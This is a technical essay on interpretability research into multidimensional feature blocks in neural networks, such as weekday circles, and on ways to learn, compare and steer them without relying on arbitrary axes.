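A test on the trained network suggests that the simplification is reasonable. He et al. replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining the network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |u|, u² and u⁴, but fell to 4.1% with u and 3.6% with u³, about the same as guessing among 23 answers. Since ReLU(u) = (u + |u|)/2, the network seems to rely on the |u| part, while the linear part cancels across neurons.

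Other work supports this. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a generalised version of the task, the input phases are independent and uniform, and each neuron's output phase is their sum. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built this way gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) treats the sum over neurons as a numerical approximation to an integral over their phases, and bounds the error. An integral over the whole circle has no preferred starting angle, so any preference for particular angles in a finite network of this kind comes from the approximation error.

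This depends on having many neurons. Memana constructs a single ReLU neuron that switches off during training. Its weights then stay frozen, spread equally over all the frequencies, so it doesn't single out even one circle.

### Curve detectors

The image network InceptionV1 uses fewer neurons to represent curve orientation, and each one detects curves within a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues compared these neurons with SAE directions and with the single curve block described earlier. Together, the neurons cover the full circle only coarsely, with gaps. SAE directions also respond to one narrow range each, but they fill most of the gaps. The block represents all the orientations as one connected curve.

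Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE directions are an artefact of the method. That is convincing for the SAE, since a larger dictionary could divide the same curve into more pieces. It is less convincing for the neurons, which are the network's own units. Their preferred orientations are properties of InceptionV1, whatever the shape of the data. The tuning curves alone can't show whether later layers respond differently at those orientations than at the ones in between.

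Some neurons take input from the plane of the second wave but not from the plane of the first. This is good evidence for separating the planes within the block, but it doesn't determine axes within either plane.

### Using the weekday circle

An analyst can test whether a block matters to a language model's answer by changing the block and checking whether the answer changes. Engels and colleagues did this with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of day and interval, and with 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it also has weekday and month circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

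Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the day's name to five principal components, then fitted a linear map, or *probe*, from these to evenly spaced points on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged.

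The plane they found by clustering SAE directions, without using the day labels, worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the scores of the original and target answers by 2.01 on average, against 2.58 for the fitted probe. When they reused both in layer 6, the SAE plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the fitted probe had almost no effect. The SAE plane therefore seems to be more than a product of one layer's prompts.

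They also set the activation to points at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2, including points where the model's own activations don't occur. The results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

These experiments are strong evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but they cannot support a choice of axes, because the intervention is the same whichever point on the circle is chosen as the start. They also show only that the model uses the circle to identify the day named in the prompt, not how it then adds two days.

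### Llama adds in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The paper tested whether the model instead adds by turning the day's point around the weekday circle, much as the small networks do, and found that it does not.

The experimenters first located the calculation by copying small subspaces of the activation from one prompt to another. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act, the final position of the prompt holds the starting month and the interval in a form they can swap. Just after, it holds the answer. But they cannot reliably detect a weekday or month circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the starting day or month is visible throughout, but at the position where the prompt names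 that day or month.

The researchers then copied activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February. Copying from a month question into a sum made the model give the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made it name a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but copying them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the total modulo 12.

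The totals do lie on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues found these circles using ordinary sums, then changed the answers to calendar questions by moving activations around them. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do so, which suggests that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation.

28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period, and the groups write to mutually perpendicular planes. The computation therefore clearly singles out these planes. Inside a plane, the neurons' contributions add up to a vector that points to the total, so one neuron's direction need not mean anything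 by itself. But each plane has fewer than five neurons on average, too few to assume that their individual directions cancel out.

Period 2 is an exception because it needs only one axis. For a whole number n, sin(2πn/2) is always zero and cos(2πn/2) is 1 or −1, so the "circle" is a line with even numbers at one end and odd numbers at the other. Two neurons push activations in opposite directions along it. Without them, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. A plot of the weekday ring would not show this parity axis.

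These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own position, before the addition. Changing the input day changes the answer, whatever method the model uses to add. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may work differently. For Llama, an analyst who wants to interpret directions in the addition should look at the base-10 planes rather than the weekday ring.

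### A special basis for the whole space

A different question is whether a network favours the coordinates of its whole activation space, which are the d numbers the computer stores for each activation. Researchers call favoured coordinates a *privileged basis*. A layer's neurons have one by design because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and this can affect what the network learns. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) built an activation function whose special directions the experimenter can rotate. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reported that representations tended to line up with those directions wherever they pointed.

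The *residual stream*, the vector that a transformer's layers share, has no such built-in reason to favor particular directions, because the layers use it only through linear maps. But in 2023, Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They measured the effect by the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation. If features point in random directions, this kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher in the model, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. This measure differs from the kurtosis tests for a block, which compare many activations along one direction.

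Elhage and colleagues ruled out the model's normalisation step as the cause and made rounding errors look unlikely. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights in training, but couldn't prove it. Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, so a gradient of (1, 0.1) produces a step at 45 degrees. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees before the step and back afterwards, the same gradient can produce a step at 0 degrees.

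Later experiments confirmed the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps rotate with the coordinates. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp, and about 3 with SGD. They then ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates and changed the attention mechanism, which together reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

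At larger scale, Adam is not the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With Adam, the excess kurtosis was 1,819. Switching most of the weights to Muon, an optimiser whose steps rotate with the coordinates, lowered it only to 1,575, and using Muon for the word embeddings too lowered it to 361. It fell to 0.04 when they combined Muon with normalisation that uses a single scale and an extra matrix that spreads out the embeddings.

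Adam's effect also appears in the smaller spaces inside attention heads, which compare *query* and *key* vectors by their dot products. Rotating both sets of vectors together does not change the model's output. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such rotations. The pairs remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%.

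A privileged basis for the whole space does not by itself give a block its own axes. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a randomly oriented plane is nearly perpendicular to every coordinate axis. A unit coordinate vector's projection onto the plane has a typical length of only 0.022, and the 4,096 projections point in all directions within the plane, so they single out no pair of directions there. Conversely, four points at the corners of a square suggest the same two axes within their plane, whatever the plane's orientation in the larger space.

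Rotating the whole model separates the two cases. Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of a model with a simplified normalisation step, adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and found almost no change in performance. This removes the special role of the stored coordinates but rotates a block's points and reading directions together, so any axes that those points and weights single out remain.

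The two can coincide if a block contains one of the extreme coordinates. That coordinate may then stand out as a long axis, which an analyst could easily mistake for part of the feature. Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text, because the same ones are extreme whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with these coordinates. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence that an axis along an extreme coordinate tracks something in the input.

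## Learn, compare and steer blocks without relying on arbitrary axes

Most practical work with a feature block doesn't need axes. An analyst can learn the block from data, check whether it also appears in a second training run, and use it to change a model's output, all with quantities that don't depend on which axes are chosen for the block.

### Learning subspaces from their norms

In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) learned subspaces from photographs to explain *complex cells* in the visual cortex. These cells respond to stripes of a particular orientation whatever the pattern's *phase*, which is the position of its light and dark bands.

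Hyvärinen and Hoyer describe the model in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*. Each image patch is a sum of basic patterns multiplied by coefficients, and the coefficients form groups of four. Different groups are independent, but within a group the probability density depends only on the length of the coefficient vector z. One density they suggest is

ln p(z) = −α‖z‖ + β,

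where α and β are constants. After whitening, the likelihood of the images depends only on the norms ‖z‖ of the groups. Rotating the four filters within a group changes no norm, while mixing filters from different groups generally does. Maximising the likelihood therefore returns a set of subspaces, each with an arbitrary frame.

They applied the model to patches of 16 × 16 pixels from wildlife photographs, reduced to 160 dimensions by PCA, and obtained 40 subspaces. The four filters in each subspace had similar orientations, stripe widths and positions, but very different phases. The norm of a block's coefficients can ignore phase. For example, in a block of two filters, one matching a cosine pattern and the other a sine pattern, stripes with phase φ produce the coefficients (cos φ, sin φ), whose norm is always 1. The phase is the angle within the block, and any two phases a quarter of a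 cycle apart would work equally well as axes.

The model assumes that the coefficients in each group have a round distribution, so its success doesn't show that the real distribution is round. An analyst can still test the coefficients for preferred axes afterwards.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues apply the same principle to activations. They assume that an activation x is a sum of contributions from a few blocks, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each block is active with probability π, and an active block's coefficient vector is equally likely to lie anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of radius R. The most probable coefficients then minimise

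½‖x − Σ V_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks),

where λ = σ² ln[(1 − π)vol/π] and vol is the ball's volume. The second term is a simple count because the assumed density is constant inside the ball, so every active block adds the same amount to the negative log-probability.

They also argue that a penalty on a block should not depend on the block's frame. By the rotation identity, an analyst can describe the same contribution with z or Qz, so a penalty on the contribution itself must be the same for both. Rotations can turn z into any other vector of the same length, so the penalty can depend only on ‖z‖.

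If the data do have axes, though, a penalty that uses them may describe the coefficients better. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that rotating a sparse dictionary generally destroys the sparsity of its coefficients, whereas the PCA loss stays the same under rotation.

Minimising the objective exactly is infeasible in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations.

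| Version | How it computes and selects coefficients | Axes within a block |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | a separate linear encoder, then the k blocks with the largest norms | need not be perpendicular |
| Grassmannian | projection onto each block's frame, times one shared scale, then the k blocks with the largest norms | orthonormal |
| Group Lasso | a separate linear encoder, then every coefficient vector shrinks by a threshold; the loss also penalises the sum of the norms | need not be perpendicular |

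When the axes aren't orthonormal, ‖z‖ can differ from the length of the block's contribution. An analyst who uses the Vanilla or Group Lasso version should compute an orthonormal frame for the block and express the contributions in it before measuring distances or angles.

Shrinking each coordinate separately can change a block's direction, unlike shrinking the whole block. If z = (3, 4) and the threshold is 1, the Group Lasso version reduces the length from 5 to 4 and returns (2.4, 3.2), which points in the same direction. Shrinking each coordinate by 1 returns (2, 3), which is turned about 3 degrees towards the second axis. In a frame whose first axis runs through the point, shrinking each coordinate would turn (5, 0) into (4, 0) and keep the direction, so the result depends on the frame. ReLU depends on the frame even more strongly, because it allows only non-negative coefficients and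 so covers only a quarter of the plane when the two axes are perpendicular.

Fel and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data in which each point was the sum of a few known features, including lines, circles, spheres and tori. They matched every feature to the block that best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance the block reconstructed. The three versions reached an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 of an ideal method, while an ordinary SAE reached about 0.53. This shows that the methods work when the assumptions behind block sparsity hold, as they do in these data, but the test doesn't show that real activations satisfy those assumptions.

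They also modified SMixAE, another method for multidimensional features, to allow negative coefficients and select whole blocks by norm. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much ReLU alone had lowered the original score.

The correct blocks for the image model DINOv3 are unknown, so they measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several coefficients as active. Choosing 1 of 100 planar blocks takes 6.6 bits, while choosing any 2 of 200 separate directions takes 14.3. But larger blocks have more coefficients to transmit. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used only two to four. That estimate depends on the variances along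 the principal axes, so it is the same in every frame.

### Why an L1 penalty adds directions

Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a point at distance 1 from the origin, this sum is 1 if the point lies on an axis, but 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if it lies midway between two axes. Adding a third dictionary direction through the midway point reduces its sum to 1.

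Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) turn this observation into a theorem in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider a feature whose points are uniform on a sphere of radius t, and a penalty of strength λ that is small compared with t. If the dictionary has a spare direction, an orthonormal frame for the feature's subspace is not optimal, because turning the spare direction towards the gap between the axes lowers the loss. Repeating the argument gives a number of directions proportional to (t/λ)^(b−1), which is why an SAE may cover a ring with many directions.

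Their alternative, the *subspace-aware sparse autoencoder* (SASA), keeps the blocks whose coefficients have the largest norms. If E is a block's encoder and D its decoder, the product DE maps an activation to the block's contribution. SASA penalises the sum of the singular values of DE, which discourages blocks from using unnecessary dimensions. Rotating a block's coefficients changes neither their norm nor DE.

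For the same spherical feature, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every best solution puts the whole feature in one block, provided the block has enough dimensions and λ is below t²/b. The block's decoder spans the correct subspace, and they describe the remaining freedom as the choice of block and a rotation within it. The best map can be worked out directly:

DE = (1 − λb/(2t²))P.

This is the projection onto the subspace, slightly shrunk, and it contains no information about axes. The theorem assumes that the feature is perfectly round, so there are no axes to recover. It also assumes a single feature without noise. In that setting any b linearly independent activations determine the subspace, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing which solution optimizes the objective. Dalili and Mahdavi caution that learning a subspace doesn't automatically provide interpretable coordinates inside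 it.

In a comparison on GPT-2 with equal training data, SASA reduced *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. SASA's average absorption rate was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for the best of five ordinary SAEs. Its interpretability score was about the same as the best SAE's (0.833 versus 0.840), and it explained slightly less of the variance.

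### Recovering blocks from an ordinary SAE

An analyst with a trained SAE can try to reassemble its directions into blocks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of directions spans the feature's subspace and responds to every point of the feature. In *shattering*, different directions respond to different parts of the feature. In *dilution*, many overlapping directions respond, but no small group accounts for the whole feature.

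Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B were tested on how well a limited number of their directions could reconstruct features such as weekdays, years and colours. The explained variance kept rising as directions were added, well past the number of dimensions each feature occupied, which indicates that each feature was diluted across many directions. A single SAE direction is therefore usually a poor guide to such a feature.

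To find the directions that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each one was active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1), and fitted the *Ising model*

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. After allowing for all the other directions, Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured features produce mostly positive links and shattered features produce strongly negative ones, so either sign can reveal a group.

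In a test with three features and three directions for each, these links and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between the directions failed to separate them. This makes sense for captured features, because two directions that span a plane can be perpendicular and so have zero cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is still worth trying, because the test had only nine directions and Engels and colleagues found weekday circles by clustering similar directions.

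*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead groups directions that lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, even if they point in very different directions. Any two directions lie in a plane, so a planar group is informative only if it contains at least three directions.

Once a group is found, we can replace its directions with the projection P onto their span. Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting activations this way reproduced the geometry of the weekdays and colours better than using the strengths of individual SAE features as coordinates.

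### Matching directions across runs is misleading

If a feature is real, a second training run should usually find it too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose measuring agreement between two dictionaries by pairing their directions one to one in the way that maximizes the average absolute cosine between partners. This average reached about 0.80 for SAEs with a fixed number of active features, trained on language-model activations.

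*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which such matching should succeed. One is that all the best solutions contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. A block learned from norms violates this condition because every rotated frame is an equally good solution.

Suppose two runs find exactly the same plane, but one frame has turned by an angle φ relative to the other. The matching score is then the larger of |cos φ| and |sin φ|, so it is never below 0.71. If every angle is equally likely, the average is

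2√2/π ≈ 0.90.

The two runs' axes therefore look nearly the same by this score, although they are unrelated. But in larger blocks, two runs that found the same subspace may appear to have found different ones, because the average score for axes rotated randomly within the same subspace falls to 0.83 in three dimensions and to roughly 0.3 in 70 dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that equivalent bases of this kind may explain why SAE features often change between runs, which is plausible but needs testing for each feature. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested it on a model that predicts protein structures. Five SAE features that responded to particular functional sites in proteins had poor matches in other runs, with scores from 0.21 to 0.41. Their average subspace agreement was also low, at 0.13, compared with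 0.36 for features that identified amino acids. It should have been much higher if the runs had merely chosen different bases for a shared subspace. Rotation therefore doesn't seem to explain these mismatches, though the sample is small and a different grouping of the features might give another result.

### Comparing subspaces and shapes

Let V and V′ be the frames from two runs, with projections P and P′. For blocks of the same dimension, the simplest measure of agreement is the overlap

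tr(PP′)/b,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random b-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap is b/d. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions therefore have an expected overlap of only 0.0005, although real activations occupy some directions much more than others, so random blocks from the same data make a fairer baseline.

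The *principal angles* give more detail. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of VᵀV′. Changing the frames turns this matrix into QVᵀV′Rᵀ, with Q and R orthogonal, which leaves the singular values unchanged. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines.

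It is best to report all the angles between two subspaces. Two planes that share a line have a smallest angle of zero, but their other angle can be 60 degrees, which gives an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses only the smallest angle to compare the subspaces that represent two quantities in image-recognition networks. The smallest angle can show whether two subspaces have any direction nearly in common, but not whether they are the same subspace.

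Two runs may also find the same subspace but assign different coefficients to the inputs. *Orthogonal Procrustes alignment* tests for this. Given coefficient vectors zᵢ and z′ᵢ for the same inputs, it finds the rotation Q that minimises

Σ ‖Qzᵢ − z′ᵢ‖².

The rotation Q that best maps one block's coefficients zᵢ onto the other's z′ᵢ is ABᵀ, where ASBᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ z′ᵢzᵢᵀ. The remaining error measures how much the two sets of coefficients differ after this rotation. Because the method uses only coefficients, it can also compare blocks from different models, whose activation spaces share no coordinates. Large blocks need many inputs, because a rotation with many free angles can fit a small sample by chance. An analyst can guard against this by fitting Q on some inputs and measuring the error on others.

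| Measure | What good agreement supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of single directions | the same axes, but only if the score is close to 1 | identical subspaces with different frames |
| Overlap of projections | the same subspace | which directions disagree |
| All principal angles | the same subspace, or a shared part of it | different arrangements of points inside it |
| Procrustes error | the same arrangement of points | whether the blocks lie in the same place |
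| Distance of Q from a signed permutation | the same axes, if each run chose them by a stated criterion | whether those axes mean anything |

The last row applies to preferred bases. If both runs choose axes by varimax, for instance, the fitted Q should do little more than reorder the axes and flip some signs. The runs should use separate samples of text, because a chance asymmetry in a shared sample could produce the same axes twice.

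### Steering with points instead of axes

An instruction such as "add 2 to the first coordinate" produces different activations in different frames. An analyst can avoid this problem by defining the change through labelled examples. If m_Mon and m_Thu are the average activations for Monday and Thursday, the change

x′ = x + P(m_Thu − m_Mon)

moves an activation from Monday towards Thursday within the block. It depends only on the projection and the two averages, and it preserves the activation's individual deviation from Monday's average. To remove that deviation as well, the analyst can use x′ = x + P(m_Thu − x), which sets the block's contribution to Thursday's average.

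Changing a feature's strength doesn't need axes either. If c is the centre of the points, x′ = x + (s − 1)P(x − c) multiplies the distance from c within the block by s and leaves the direction unchanged.

Steering along a straight line can move an activation off a curved feature, even when the direction is well defined. On a ring of radius 1, a step of length 1 from Monday along the tangent towards Tuesday ends 45 degrees further round, close to Tuesday's angle of 51.4 degrees, but 1.41 from the centre, outside the ring. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single SAE features is often unreliable. Following the ring avoids the problem, but we need separate evidence that the model uses the arcs between labelled points.

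Fel and colleagues steered the image generator SDXL by setting whole blocks to values that occurred in real activations. In a 16-dimensional block for pretzels, different values produced different kinds of pretzel. For blocks representing hats, men and coffee, they fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid to the points and generated an image at each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, but the grid's two axes had no clear meaning. These examples suggest that an analyst can explore a block without naming its axes, but they are selected pictures and don't measure how reliably the method works.

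### Reporting a block

| The same in every frame | Dependent on the frame |
|---|---|
| the norm of a coefficient vector | any single coordinate |
| the distance between Monday and Thursday | their separation along the first axis |
| the angle between two days, measured from a stated centre | the angle between a day and the first axis |
| the order of the days round the ring, ignoring direction | whether they run clockwise |
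| the variances along the principal axes | the name "weekend" for the first coordinate |

With labels, an analyst can replace "clockwise" by "from Monday towards Tuesday", which means the same in every frame.

To check whether a whole analysis depends on arbitrary axes, one can draw a random orthogonal matrix Q, replace V by VQᵀ and every z by Qz, and run the analysis again. If a reported number changes, the analysis needs either a criterion for choosing the frame or a different definition of that number. An analysis that selects axes by a criterion such as PCA should select the same ones again, apart from order and sign.

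The worked example below uses the three-dimensional block that combined a weekday ring with an independent line for the formality of the text. Its numbers are invented, and its two runs use separate samples of text.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | the model, layer, position in the text, prompts and frequency of each day |
| Learning method | Grassmannian featurizer with b = 3; selection by norm, so the learned frame is arbitrary |
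| Geometry | ordinary dot product; centre at the equally weighted average of the seven daily means |
| Agreement between runs | principal angles of 5, 8 and 12 degrees; overlap 0.98 |
| Smaller parts | a weekday plane and a formality line, with no more dependence than in shuffled data |
| Findings that need no frame | seven days in calendar order, with gaps of 47 to 56 degrees |
| Axes with a criterion | the formality line, chosen by independence; 9 degrees apart in the two runs |
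| Axes chosen by convention | the first weekday axis passes through Monday and the second lies on Tuesday's side |
| Steering | from Monday's average to Thursday's, with random changes of the same size for comparison |

Comparing the learned frames direction by direction might have given these two runs a score of only about 0.8, even though their subspaces nearly coincide.
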